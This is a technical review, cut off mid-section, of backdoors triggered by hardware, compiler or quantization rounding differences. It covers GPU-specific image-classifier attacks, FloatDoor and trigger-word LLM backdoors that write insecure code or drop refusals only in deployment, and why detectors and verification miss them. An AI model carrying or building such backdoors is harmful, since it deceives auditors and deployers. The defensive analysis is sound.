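Möller and colleagues ran their experiments on five Nvidia set-ups, namely an H100, an A100, a virtual partition of an A100, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They attacked three public ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S consist mainly of convolutions, while the Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and processes them mostly with linear and attention layers. For every pair of GPUs, they ran 100 attacks on each model, each time starting from a fresh copy and using a new photograph chosen at random from the ImageNet training set.

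They also tried to make one GPU give the wrong label while all the others kept the correct one. In the table, "pairs" is a GPU's float32 success rate averaged over its pairings with each of the other four, and "alone" is the success rate for singling it out.

| GPU | ViT, pairs | ViT, alone | ResNet, pairs | ResNet, alone | EfficientNet, pairs | EfficientNet, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
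| H100 | 94% | 64% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| A100 | 98% | 90% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| A100 partition | 98% | 93% | 75% | not tested | 100% | 94% |
| A40 | 94% | 69% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| RTX 6000 | 94% | 66% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Both 75% figures come from one pair, the A100 and its partition. The two computed ResNet identically in float32, so the attack always failed between them and always worked against the other three GPUs. The team left the partition out of the ResNet tests for singling out one GPU. Zhang and colleagues met the same obstacle with the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti.

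According to Möller and colleagues, all the other pairs were above 94%. This slightly overstates the results for ViT, where the 94% averages have a standard deviation of six points across pairs, so some pairs must have been lower. The overall finding still holds because even the weaker pairs succeeded in the large majority of attempts.

Using 16-bit formats made the attack slightly more reliable. Every average in float16 and bfloat16 was at least 99.75%, except for the A100 and its partition on ResNet. Even these two seem to have differed in some 16-bit runs, because their averages of 75.75% in float16 and 75.5% in bfloat16 are only possible if they disagreed in at least three of their 100 runs in float16 and at least two in bfloat16.

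The backdoored models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. At that rate, a classifier with 80% accuracy would drop to 79.84%, misclassifying 16 more pictures in 10,000. Even a deployer who had the original model would find it hard to distinguish this drop from ordinary variation between training runs.

An ablation on ViT separates the contributions of the two steps:

| Steps used | Success rate |
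|---|---|
| Moving the boundary only | 56% |
| Boundary and reordered hidden units | 90% |
| Boundary and flipped bits | 94% |
| All three | 96% |

Moving the boundary accounts for more than half of the attack's success. Once a photograph is close enough to a tie, two GPUs often classify it differently, and the search through copies mainly helps with the remaining cases. Reordering alone achieved 90% success, and it makes the second step hard to detect in the weights because it leaves every weight's value unchanged. Reordering needs two consecutive linear layers, so ViT was the only one of the three models that could use it. The attacks on the other two relied on flipped bits.

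The attack became less successful as the number of photographs grew. Möller and colleagues tried to plant backdoors for two to five unrelated photographs in one model. Success stayed above 50% for up to four photographs, but they describe the attack as ineffective for larger sets. Each photograph needs its own local change to the boundary, and the changes interfere with one another and with the model's general performance. Chance probably contributes too. If a copy of the model has a 10% probability of giving different results on different GPUs for any one photograph, and the photographs are independent, the probability that it does so for all four is one in 10,000.

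### Where the difference arises

A deployer might hope to find the backdoor in some particular layer. To see where the GPUs' results diverge, Möller and colleagues ran a backdoored model partly on one GPU and partly on the other. They computed the first i layers on GPU 1, copied the intermediate result to GPU 2 and finished there. They then calculated

δ_i = logit of GPU 1's label − logit of GPU 2's label

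When i = 0, the whole model runs on GPU 2, so δ is negative. When all the layers run on GPU 1, δ is positive. δ changes sign somewhere in between, and the layers that move it most contribute most to the disagreement. If δ jumps from −1 to 0.9 after the first layer and then stays there, that layer is responsible. If the sequence is instead something like −1, −0.6, −0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 1, no single layer is responsible.

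For an A100 and an H100, the ViT traces were of the first kind. The jump came at the opening layer, which turns patches of the picture into numbers and is the model's only convolution. In ResNet and EfficientNet, δ wandered up and down like a random walk and ended on the other side of zero. To check that these traces were typical, the team added up the size of the change at each layer over many backdoored models:

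Δ_i = Σ |δ_i − δ_(i−1)|

The totals confirmed the pattern, but the profile depended on the pair of GPUs. On some pairs, ViT's convolution gave identical results, leaving only small differences in the linear and attention layers. The paper is inconsistent about which pairs these are, because it includes the A100 and H100 after using that pair to illustrate the jump. However, it consistently reports that the attack still worked when the convolution results were identical.

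Möller and colleagues then restricted the second step to bit flips in that opening convolution. The success rate fell only from 96% to 95%, even though the layer computes identically on some of the pairs. Changing a layer alters the inputs to later layers, which can change how those layers round. An attacker can therefore edit one layer and make two machines diverge in another, so comparing machines layer by layer won't reliably lead a deployer to the altered weights.

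Möller and colleagues conclude from this that the attack can work in any model whose results differ at all between the target machines. The mechanism makes that plausible for classifiers, but the evidence comes from three image models, and they ran the single-layer test only on ViT.

### What limits the attack

Even a new photograph of the same stop sign would probably not activate the backdoor, because it is a different input with its own margin. The chosen file also has to reach the model almost unchanged. When the team tested random input noise as a countermeasure, the backdoors kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 float32 steps, then quickly failed. One brightness level in an 8-bit image spans tens of thousands of these steps, so resizing the image or resaving it as a JPEG would probably disable the backdoor.

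The attacker also has little control over the wrong label. L_tie closes the gap between the top class and the second-place class, which for a natural photograph will often be similar. A model might confuse two kinds of traffic sign but is unlikely to confuse a traffic sign with a dog. This isn't reliable protection, since similar classes can have very different consequences, as "stop" and "speed limit" do. The pairwise experiments count any disagreement between the GPUs as a success, whatever the wrong label is and whichever GPU gives it.

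All the attacks used a batch size of one. In the team's tests, changing the batch size disabled some backdoors and left others almost intact, so an attacker who doesn't know the server's batch size can't be sure the backdoor will work.

All five set-ups also came from one manufacturer. Möller and colleagues chose this because different manufacturers also use different software, and they wanted any disagreement to come from the hardware. They consider the choice conservative, and their earlier results support this. At least for convolutional networks, images that gave different results on a CPU library and Nvidia's GPU library were much easier to find than images that gave different results on two CPU libraries. But Möller and colleagues did not measure how often the backdoor itself works between manufacturers, such as between an Nvidia and an AMD GPU.

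An attacker who controls training could teach the model to mislabel one photograph on every machine, and a deployer without that photograph would miss the error in ordinary testing. Adding a processor trigger helps the attacker only when someone does have the photograph, because the error disappears when they run the photograph again on a development GPU. The trigger is therefore more useful for misleading an investigation than for passing a routine accuracy test.

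Loose and colleagues describe the method as limited to "simple classifiers", in which a minimal difference between platforms can be enough to change a label. "Simple" is an understatement for models that distinguish 1,000 classes, but the point is sound, because the attack brings one known input to a decision boundary and needs only one label to change. A language model receives requests that nobody can list in advance and produces an answer over many steps, so a nearly tied score on one chosen input would give an attacker very little control over it.

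## Language models that respond to the machine they run on

A backdoor that works on any input needs a signal from the machine that is present whatever the user types, which a near-tie on one chosen input doesn't provide. Two attacks from 2026 create this signal by enlarging the tiny numerical difference between machines, or between two ways of executing the model, until it becomes a stable value inside the network. The attacker then trains later layers to change the output when that value appears. In FloatDoor, which Loose and colleagues published in June, the platform alone is the trigger. The attack that Wang and colleagues published in May also needs a certain word in the prompt.

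### Differences inside the network

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list. If h(x; A) is the list at some layer for prompt x on platform A, and h(x; B) is the list for the same prompt on platform B, the difference is

Δ(x) = h(x; A) − h(x; B)

Loose and colleagues measured Δ for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model, running in bfloat16 on 23 platforms. These included Nvidia GPUs, Google's AI chips (TPUs), Apple computers, and server CPUs from Intel, AMD, Amazon and Alibaba. Most pairs of platforms already differed at the first layer, and the difference grew with each later layer.

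Only two pairs of processors gave the same results throughout, one pair from Intel and one from AMD. None of these four chips supports bfloat16 directly, so their software uses float32 arithmetic instead, which has much smaller rounding errors. Four Apple chips also gave matching results when the model ran on their CPUs, but not on their built-in GPUs. Some platforms ran different serving software, so not every difference comes from the chip.

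### FloatDoor

The deployed model runs on one platform at a time, so it can't compare the two platforms' lists of numbers. Suppose a weighted sum of the numbers in the list is 3.001 on platform A and 3.000 on platform B for one prompt, and 1.001 and 1.000 for another. A layer that receives 3.001 can't determine the platform from it, because the sum varies far more between prompts than between platforms. If training changes the network so that the sum is around 50 on A and −50 on B for every prompt, a later layer can determine the platform from the sign alone.

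Möller and colleagues had to find disagreements between GPUs by trial and error, because gradients don't reflect how each GPU rounds. Loose and colleagues instead run the original model on each platform and save the output of its early layers. They never change those layers, since new weights would round differently. The saved outputs contain the difference between platforms as ordinary data, so the next few layers can learn to enlarge that difference. The attacker therefore needs the target platform for recording and testing, but can train on a single machine.

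The enlarged signal appears at a marker that the software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. Every conversation contains this marker, so the backdoor doesn't depend on what the user writes. Training also keeps the model's answers close to the original model's and penalizes general growth of the numbers in the list, which would be an easy way to enlarge the difference. A second round of training changes only later layers, which learn to give one output on the target platform and another elsewhere. The finished file has the same structure as the original model.

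As a first test, Loose and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to begin each reply with an invisible character that identifies the platform. The table shows how often the character was correct on new prompts.

| Platforms to distinguish | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 and Alibaba Yitian-710 (a CPU) | 96% |
| Nvidia H200 and A100 | 99% |
| Nvidia H200 and H100 | 92% |
| Amazon Graviton (a CPU), Google TPU and Nvidia H200 | 98% |
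| Nvidia H200, A100 and DGX Spark | 95% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two platforms and 33% with three. The H200 and H100, which belong to the same generation, were the hardest pair to tell apart, but the marker was wrong only 8% of the time. Scores on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

The second test used the larger Qwen3-8B, with an A100 as the target machine and an H200 as the auditor's machine. Loose and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code on the A100 and secure code on the H200, then tested it on Python tasks that other researchers had designed to elicit insecure code. An automatic code analyser found vulnerabilities in 49.0% of the test scenarios on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. The rate was 11.8% for a baseline model that had the enlarged signal but no training to act on it.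 An auditor with only the H200 would see a rate about four points above that baseline, with a standard deviation of more than three points across repeated runs.

The test was probably small. The three percentages match 25, 8 and 6 cases out of 51, which would fit 17 scenarios run three times each. A gap of 33 points is still too large to be explained by chance, but the 49% rate could easily be ten points higher or lower in a larger test. The baseline also leaves out the original, unaltered Qwen3-8B, although Loose and colleagues note that it also writes vulnerable code in some of these scenarios.

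FloatDoor is less selective than a backdoor that affects only a single photograph. It raises the rate of insecure code on all kinds of requests, so anyone who ran the same coding tasks on an A100 would notice. It stays hidden only if the auditor uses a different platform.

The measurements of Δ cover many more platforms than the tests of the attack. Loose and colleagues tested the invisible character on the five sets of platforms in the table and the insecure code on one pair, all with models from the Qwen3 family. They fixed the batch size at one, so the attack might fail on a server that uses larger batches. The signal also disappeared when the model ran in float32.

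### Optimized execution plus a word

Wang and colleagues use a difference in execution on one machine. A tester usually runs a downloaded model in PyTorch's ordinary mode, which carries out one operation after another, and a production server runs an optimized version. They studied three kinds of optimization:

- Compilation with Inductor, PyTorch's own compiler.
- CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it to save the time spent launching each one.
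- Quantization to 8-bit integers.

The first experiments targeted single prompts, using the near-tie method already used on image classifiers. They covered 16 combinations of model and task, with ten chosen prompts in each. Between 80% and 100% of the prompts got the correct answer before compilation and the attacker's answer after it. The attack sometimes reduced accuracy on other prompts. On a sentiment task, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 100% to about 80%.

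To make the backdoor work on any prompt that contains a trigger word, Wang and colleagues enlarge the difference between ordinary and optimized execution at gates in one of the last layers. These gates let positive values through and largely suppress negative ones. Wang and colleagues edit some of the gates' weights so that, when the trigger word is present, the gates receive mostly negative values in ordinary execution and mostly positive values in optimized execution. The threshold that Chen and colleagues placed in image classifiers works on the same principle. Later layers then learn to give the attacker's answer when the gates are open and the correct answer otherwise. In the finished models, the scores in the two modes are almost identical through the early and middle layers and diverge sharply near the edited gates.

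The attack works much better when the signal is enlarged first. Wang and colleagues compared editing the gates with training models directly on the desired behaviour, using Inductor on two tasks. With direct training, 57.4% of inputs containing the word got the attacker's answer after compilation, and only 59.0% kept the correct answer before it. With edited gates, the figures were 86.0% and 89.5%. Directly trained Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer every time, both before and after compilation. This is an ordinary backdoor, which a tester who knew the word could find without compiling the model.

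The main experiments tested seven models, each with one to eight billion weights, on four tasks. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of a film review, decide whether a medical treatment was safe, decide whether a physical action was safe, and choose between two software tools. Each task had two possible answers, and the researchers compared the model's scores for them instead of letting it write freely. The table shows how often inputs with the trigger word got the attacker's answer. The last column is calculated from the share that kept the correct answer, since there were only two answers.

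| Optimization | Attacker's answer, optimized | Attacker's answer, ordinary execution |
|---|---|---|
| Inductor | 85.1% | 10.9% |
| CUDA Graphs | 61.7% | about 41% |
| 8-bit quantization | 95.4% | 3.6% |

The effect in the middle row is much weaker than a success rate of 61.7% suggests. The two modes differ by only about 20 points, and a tester who tried the word in ordinary execution would see wrong answers in two cases out of five. The 61.7% also seems to leave out Mistral-7B, the least successful model, since the results for all seven models average 59.8%. A weak effect is plausible because replaying recorded operations doesn't change the arithmetic, so any difference has to come from indirect effects, such as a different choice of kernels. Quantization changes the numbers most and gives the clearest separation.

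### When the original model already gives the attacker's answer

A success rate on a task with two answers is hard to interpret without the rate for an unmodified model, and Wang and colleagues report both. With the trigger word in the prompt and Inductor switched on, the original Llama-3.2-1B called every unsafe treatment safe, and the original Llama-3.2-3B did so 97% of the time. The original model gave the attacker's answer at least half the time in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and about 35% of the time on average across all 28. The 85.1% success rate therefore doesn't measure how many answers the attack changed.

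The difference between the two modes is better evidence. The original models answered much the same in both, while the backdoored ones gave the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time with Inductor and 10.9% without it. Where the original already answered wrongly, the attack mostly taught the model to answer correctly in ordinary execution. In that mode, the backdoored Llama-3.2-1B answered 84% of the medical questions correctly when the word was present, while the original answered none correctly. A tester using ordinary execution would therefore conclude that the backdoored model was safer.

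The sentiment task gives the cleanest results, which are hard to explain without a working backdoor. Six of the seven original models never gave the attacker's answer. After the attack, those six gave it in 64% to 100% of cases with Inductor and at most 20% without it. On one of them, Wang and colleagues also found that neither the trigger word nor the edited weights had any effect alone.

The reported accuracy on ordinary inputs is less informative, although it was 100% in nearly every case. Several original models scored 0% or 1% on the medical or physical-action task. In a balanced test, a model that always gives the same answer should get about half the questions right, so nearly all the correct answers in these tests were probably the same. A backdoored model could then have reached 100% by giving that answer whenever the word was absent. Each test also had only 80 examples, and each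 attack had only one training run.

Wang and colleagues moved the models prepared for Inductor to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The average success rate fell to 55.3%, which is higher than the 35% for the original models under Inductor but not far above guessing. The rate was at least 50% in 17 of the 28 combinations. They report that the attack transferred well on Qwen2.5-3B in the tool, physical-action and medical tasks, but the original model had already given the attacker's answer in 57%, 59% and 97% of cases on those tasks. The backdoor largely stopped working in Llama-3.2-3B after the move.

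In further tests on Qwen3-8B, the backdoor kept working after changes to the compiler settings, the prompt format and the trigger word, with success rates between 58% and 83%. Wang and colleagues report that it also kept working when batch size changed, but they varied the batch size used in training. The backdoor remains untested on a server with fluctuating traffic.

They also give one example of a safety-trained model that refuses a harmful request in ordinary execution and agrees to it in optimized execution. However, the refusal is only one sentence long, and the model then begins the same harmful answer it gives in optimized execution. They give no figures on how often this happens.

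A backdoor with a trigger word is harder to notice on the production server than FloatDoor, because ordinary prompts there get ordinary answers. But the trigger word can produce signs of the backdoor in the configuration that was checked. In *AGENTQ*, although only the 4-bit model showed the malicious behavior, adding the trigger phrase made the 16-bit model end every run with an empty reply.

### Models built to report their own number format

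Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, gave two small language models an internal signal of this kind for a harmless purpose. The altered models could answer questions about which of nine number formats, from float32 to 2-bit integers, they were running in. On the ARM processor for which Dai and Fan designed the system, the altered Qwen3-1.7B was right in 99.9% of 3,128 trials and the altered Llama-3.2-3B in 98.9%. The unmodified models were right in 11.5%, about what guessing among nine formats would give.

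The three floating-point formats are the hardest to distinguish. Both models were released in bfloat16, and converting bfloat16 weights to float32 doesn't change their values, so only the arithmetic differs between those two formats. Dai and Fan looked for traces of the format inside the unmodified Qwen3 with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values. The probe identified the coarsest integer formats almost perfectly at every layer. Among the three floating-point formats, its accuracy was 60% at the first layer, compared with 33% for guessing, and fell to chance by the middle of the network.

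In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) found the same gap between what a model's internal values contain and what the model can report. They ran four models with 8 to 32 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A probe distinguished the three levels almost perfectly right after the first quantized layer, but the models couldn't say which level they were running at. A classifier given only the models' text identified the level less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

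Dai and Fan made the faint signal usable by designing most of the pathway by hand. They added a special token near the start of every conversation and chose its stored numbers so that each format rounds them differently. On a grid with n equal steps from 0 to A, the value r × A is exact only if r × n is a whole number. One third of A is therefore exact on the three-step grid of the 2-bit format, but rounds to a quarter of A on the four-step grid of the 3-bit format. A hand-built attention head, the part of a model that copies information between tokens, carries the resulting pattern to all later positions. Dai and Fan trained only the neurons that turn the pattern into an answer. When they replaced the pattern with that of another format, the model named the other format in 86% to 87% of trials, excluding models running at 2 bits. A numerical signal can therefore control what a model writes,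 as a backdoor requires.

Training without the special token and attention head reached only 61% on a smaller set of questions. The resulting model identified most of the coarser formats but gave nearly the same answers for float32, float16, bfloat16 and 8-bit integers. This was one run of one training method, so it doesn't prove that training alone can't work. FloatDoor suggests that it can, since Loose and colleagues separated an H100 from an H200 without a special token. Their training rewarded the separation directly and used outputs recorded on the real machines, while Dai and Fan trained their neurons to name the format in a simulation of the software. Wang and colleagues likewise did much better by enlarging the signal first than by training only on the final answers.

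The hand-built signal also depends on the software and processor. Without retraining, the altered models were right in only 44% to 78% of trials on an x86 CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Most of the difference between float16 and float32 on the ARM processor arises because it accumulates float16 sums in float16. The x86 CPU and the Nvidia GPU handle those sums differently, so the difference is smaller on them, and for Llama it almost disappears. The Apple GPU computes both formats in the same way, so no training could teach a model to tell them apart there. After Dai and Fan retrained one Qwen3 model with signals from the ARM processor and the Nvidia GPU, it was right in 100% of trials on the ARM processor and 97% on the Nvidia GPU.

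A language model trained to report its quantization level can fail when the quantization changes slightly. Izawa and colleagues trained an adapter that named three quantization levels correctly every time for one quantization method. It failed on other methods, and even on the same method when a different number of weights shared a scale. It also reported 8-bit models made by an unfamiliar method as 16-bit. An attacker who relies on such a signal therefore has to match the deployed configuration closely or prepare for several.

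Dai and Fan acknowledge that their pathway could switch on a backdoor under quantization. The current version would be easy to spot because it adds neurons to most layers and a token to every conversation, whereas FloatDoor leaves the model's structure unchanged. Deployers also shouldn't rely on a supplier's model to identify its own number format, since a supplier who can train it to answer correctly can also train it to give a false answer.

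## Why inspecting data, weights and proofs misses these triggers

A deployer who receives a classifier from someone else can search the training data, measure accuracy on held-out examples, filter suspicious inputs, scan the model for backdoors, examine its weights and perhaps ask for a formal proof. Each check relies on a backdoor leaving traces in a particular place, and backdoors that depend on rounding often leave none there.

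### Training data, test data and inputs

Searching the training data works when poisoned examples created the backdoor and the deployer can see them. The attack by Möller and colleagues needs no poisoned examples, because it changes the weights of a finished model. Its target photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so a deployer with the whole dataset would find them there unaltered. Ma and colleagues did poison data for their quantization backdoor, relabelling 1% of the training images, but a supplier who does this can give the deployer the clean dataset instead.

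A held-out test set measures accuracy in the configuration being checked, where the attacker has trained the model to behave normally. Ma and colleagues' backdoored ResNet18 scored 93.93% on CIFAR-10 at full precision, slightly above the 93.44% of a clean model. Knowing the input trigger wouldn't have helped much either, because at most 1.04% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label across their nine full-precision models.

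Input filters look for anomalies, such as a patch or an odd phrase. They could catch the patch that activates a backdoor in a compiled model, but they have nothing to detect when the target is an unaltered photograph, or when the platform triggers a language model's backdoor regardless of what the user types.

### Four backdoor detectors

Backdoor detectors examine a model's behaviour more systematically than a test set does. Chen and colleagues ran four of them on their image classifiers before compilation activated the backdoors.

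**Neural Cleanse** tries to reconstruct the input trigger by searching, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If most classes of a road-sign classifier need a change to about 200 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 16, the 16-pixel change is probably a trigger that somebody trained into the model. An anomaly index measures how far the smallest change is from the typical one, and a value above 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence.

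**STRIP** examines one input at a time by making several copies, for instance 20, altering each one strongly and comparing the predicted labels. The altered copies of an ordinary stop sign get many different labels, whereas those of an image with a working trigger keep getting the attacker's label. STRIP measures this variety as entropy and treats an input as suspicious when entropy is low, meaning that the labels mostly agree.

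**SCAn** tests statistically whether the network's internal values for the images in each class form one group or two. Two groups would appear if real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a coloured square were in the same class. Chen and colleagues describe SCAn in their appendix as a test of "saturation and contrast", which doesn't fit the paper they cite for it.

For each class, MM-BD searches for the input that gives the class its largest possible margin, without trying to reconstruct a trigger. A backdoor tends to make this maximum unusually large for the attacker's class. MM-BD then computes a p-value, and a low one means that the largest of these margins would be unlikely in a clean model.

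For comparison, Chen and colleagues scanned clean models and models with an ordinary input-triggered backdoor built with BELT, a method designed to evade detectors. Neural Cleanse, SCAn and MM-BD still gave the BELT models clearly more suspicious scores than the clean ones, while the compiler-activated models scored about the same as the clean ones. The three detectors were therefore sensitive to a fairly well-hidden backdoor, as long as it was active.

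The STRIP result is harder to use because it is the reverse of the pattern expected from the method. Chen and colleagues report that images with and without the patch had distinct entropies in the clean models and overlapping entropies in the BELT models. The patch isn't a trigger in a clean model, so it shouldn't make that model's predictions more consistent. Ma and colleagues found the expected pattern with their quantization backdoor. The entropies of images with and without the trigger overlapped in the full-precision model and separated only once the model was in 8-bit form.

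Ma and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on their nine backdoored models before quantization, with these anomaly indices:

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.66 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.73 |
| ResNet50 | 56.9 | 0.71 | 1.42 |

Eight of the nine fall below Neural Cleanse's threshold of 2. The ninth is far above it, but Neural Cleanse flagged the digits 8 and 4, while the attacker's class was 0. After quantization, only four of the nine exceed the threshold, so the detector is unreliable even where the backdoor is active.

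Two more detectors failed, but their failures are weak evidence about quantization. ABS changes the value of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons with a suspiciously strong effect on the output. It missed the quantization backdoors, but it also missed ordinary backdoors in full-precision models. MNTD trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their outputs. Ma and colleagues found that it labelled nearly every model as backdoored, including clean ones, and did no better than guessing.

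Hong and colleagues found that activation clustering, which groups a network's internal values much as SCAn does, was ineffective against their quantization backdoor. They didn't test Neural Cleanse.

### No trigger to find, or the wrong configuration

One reason a detector can give a backdoored model a clean score is that the input trigger has practically no effect in the version it examines. This is the case in the compiler attack and the quantization attack of Ma and colleagues, so a better search for triggers in that version wouldn't help. Running the same detector on the compiled or quantized model might reveal the backdoor, because the trigger works there.

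Changing the configuration doesn't help Neural Cleanse or STRIP when there is no input trigger, because both depend on a pattern that works on many images. Möller and colleagues make the model mislabel one photograph, so no such pattern exists on either GPU. The quantized classifiers of Hong and colleagues that fail on a single class or a single chosen picture also lack one. FloatDoor responds to a marker present in every conversation, so no unusual phrase separates normal requests from malicious ones.

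MM-BD is poorly suited to detecting the processor backdoor, even though it doesn't depend on a particular pattern. It is designed to find classes with an unusually large margin, while the processor backdoor makes the margin at one photograph unusually small.

Deployers should therefore check which model file a detector ran on, in which configuration, and what kind of trigger it searched for. If Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor in a float32 file, that rules out very little when the product will use an 8-bit file.

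### Examining the weights

Weights are harder to judge than behaviour because a single weight in a network of ten million has no obvious correct value. An inspector could search for unusually large weights, but the quantization backdoor of Hong and colleagues probably doesn't need them, since it survived quantizers that remove outliers. The search is more likely to detect the attack in *Widening the Gap*, which does plant very large weights, although language models without a backdoor can contain large weights too.

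Hong and colleagues also tested the Hessian trace, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change slightly. They concluded that it could not serve as a detector. A model that fails when quantized ought to be unusually sensitive to such changes, and most of their compromised models were more sensitive than clean ones, but some were less sensitive.

The processor attack can leave even fewer traces. Reordering hidden units does not change any statistic that ignores the positions of the weights, such as their average or maximum.

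### What a robustness proof covers

Formal verification promises more than a scan, because it covers every input in a region instead of a sample. The usual property is robustness around one input x₀. For a small distance ε, a program called a verifier tries to prove that

logit of the original class at x − highest other logit at x > 0

for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. A complete verifier either proves this or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier calculates a cautious lower bound for the left-hand side, which is faster but sometimes leaves the question open.

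A proof of this kind doesn't rule out an input trigger such as a patch, which changes a few pixels by far more than ε. It also covers only the pictures submitted to the verifier. The photograph in a processor backdoor would probably fail verification, because its margin is almost zero and a tiny change to the pixels would flip the label. But a failure isn't strong evidence of an attack. Even the small CIFAR-10 network that Jia and Rinard (2020) trained specifically to resist such changes, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, was provably robust on only 44.73% of images.

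Verifiers typically reason about exact numbers, but both the verifier and the network run in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in the verifier's numerical solver to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

Jia and Rinard showed that a complete verifier can be wrong even about networks that nobody has tampered with. They used one called MIPVerify and proceeded in three steps:

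1. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just certify it.
2. They asked the verifier for the most dangerous image within distance ε, which kept the correct label by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic.
3. They changed the pixels of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time and without leaving the permitted region, until the real program gave another label.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing a convolution on a CPU or GPU. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

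Incomplete verifiers are safer here because their conservative bounds leave some margin for rounding error. CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still defeat it by designing the network themselves, as a malicious supplier could. One of their network's two logits is fixed at 0.0000001, and the other comes from a unit that, in exact arithmetic, outputs zero for every permitted image. CROWN proved that the unit was always off and certified the network, but in all five implementations, rounding switched the unit on for some permitted image and changed the label.

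This worked partly because CROWN merges consecutive layers into one to save time. The merged layer rounds differently from the original layers, much as a compiled model rounds differently from the uncompiled one.

### A correct proof about the wrong program

Suppose a verifier makes no numerical mistakes at all. It can still certify a network that misbehaves when deployed, if it reasons about the formula and the deployed program rounds. A supplier could add a unit that computes

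100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000

and train the later layers to swap "stop" and "speed limit" whenever the unit is 0. In exact arithmetic the unit is always 1, so the verifier correctly proves that the swap never happens. In float32 it is 1 or 0 depending on the order of addition, which may differ between the workstation and the server.

A stricter certificate doesn't solve this. The supplier can make the margin in the formula as large as it likes, so a deployer who demands a larger margin or ε just gets another correct proof about a different program from the one on the server. Jia and Rinard reject such safety allowances for a related reason. When the attacker controls the network, nothing limits how far a verifier's claim can be from the truth.

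A sound proof has to include the rounding. For a sum of n products in ordinary float32 arithmetic, a standard bound holds for every order of addition:

error ≤ about n × 2^(−24) × (sum of the absolute values of the products)

For the unit above, the bound is 3 × 2^(−24) × 200,000,001, or about 36. A verifier that used it would have to allow any value between −35 and 37. Because that range includes 0, the verifier would refuse the certificate. A unit that adds 1,000 products with absolute values totalling 10 has an error bound of only 0.0006, but later layers can enlarge this bound and add their own errors, so the verifier may also refuse certificates to networks without backdoors.

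According to Jia and Rinard, some incomplete verifiers keep upper and lower rounding bounds for sums that the program computes directly. Those bounds can fail if the deployed program uses Winograd convolution or a format such as bfloat16, so they want verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover. A certificate that doesn't include the number format and method of computation therefore doesn't apply to any particular server.

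They also describe a way to remove the error instead of bounding it. If all intermediate values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀ × s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The program's results then match those assumed in the proof, but the network has to use this coarser arithmetic from the start.

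Verifying the compiler doesn't yet catch these triggers either. Chen and colleagues point to a method that checks whether rewrites in the MLIR compiler framework preserve a program's meaning, but it handles a limited set of rewrites and looks for logical errors. Adding the same numbers in a different order is not a logical error, so the method doesn't flag it.

### What inspection can still reveal

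The processor backdoor leaves one trace in the checked configuration: the margin between the top two scores is tiny on an ordinary picture. Extrapolating from the margins that Cooper and colleagues measured in language models suggests that only about one in ten million is below 0.000001. Image classifiers may differ, but a margin that small on an unaltered photograph is worth investigating. A deployer can record margins for all important pictures, such as reference images or those in a disputed case, with almost no extra work.

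The picture must be unaltered, because a search can also produce near-ties in models without backdoors, as it did for the natural triggers of Chen and colleagues. Recording margins also doesn't help against backdoors that enlarge the numerical difference inside the network, since their final scores needn't be close.

A supplier can also disguise a small margin. Jia and Rinard suggest multiplying the logits by 10^7 and limiting the result to between −2 and 2. In their network, this turns a margin of 0.0000001 into 1. The rounding errors grow by the same factor, so the label still flips. Replacing the single multiplication with several layers that each multiply by 10 would hide the suspicious constant. An inspector therefore needs to compare the margin with the size of the model's rounding errors. Unexplained scaling layers at the end of a network are also a warning sign.

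Comparing a model with a trusted original gives stronger evidence, when an original exists. If a supplier claims to redistribute a public model unchanged, the deployer can compare cryptographic hashes, which will differ if even one bit has changed. If the hashes differ, comparing the weights may show why. A harmless conversion from bfloat16 to float32 leaves every value the same. Reordering hidden units makes the weights look very different when compared position by position, but the same groups of weights reappear in a different order. A supplier has little legitimate reason to reorder them.

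Comparing a model's weights with the original's is less useful if the supplier openly fine-tuned the model, because ordinary fine-tuning also makes small changes to many weights. A model trained to order has no original to compare against. Where an original exists, it must be trustworthy, because an exact match shows only that the copy is accurate, and the original may itself contain a backdoor.

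## Testing the model in the form and on the machine that will run it

Even without a trustworthy original, a deployer can compare a model with itself by running the same inputs in the checked and the deployed configuration. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the deployed configuration and record it.
2. Run the accuracy, safety and backdoor tests in that configuration.
3. Run the same inputs in the checked configuration, and compare the labels and logits.
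4. Examine every disagreement and every very small margin.

The second step can expose some backdoors without any comparison. For example, running an ordinary test set on a quantized road-sign classifier will show whether it gets every stop sign wrong.

### Fixing the configuration

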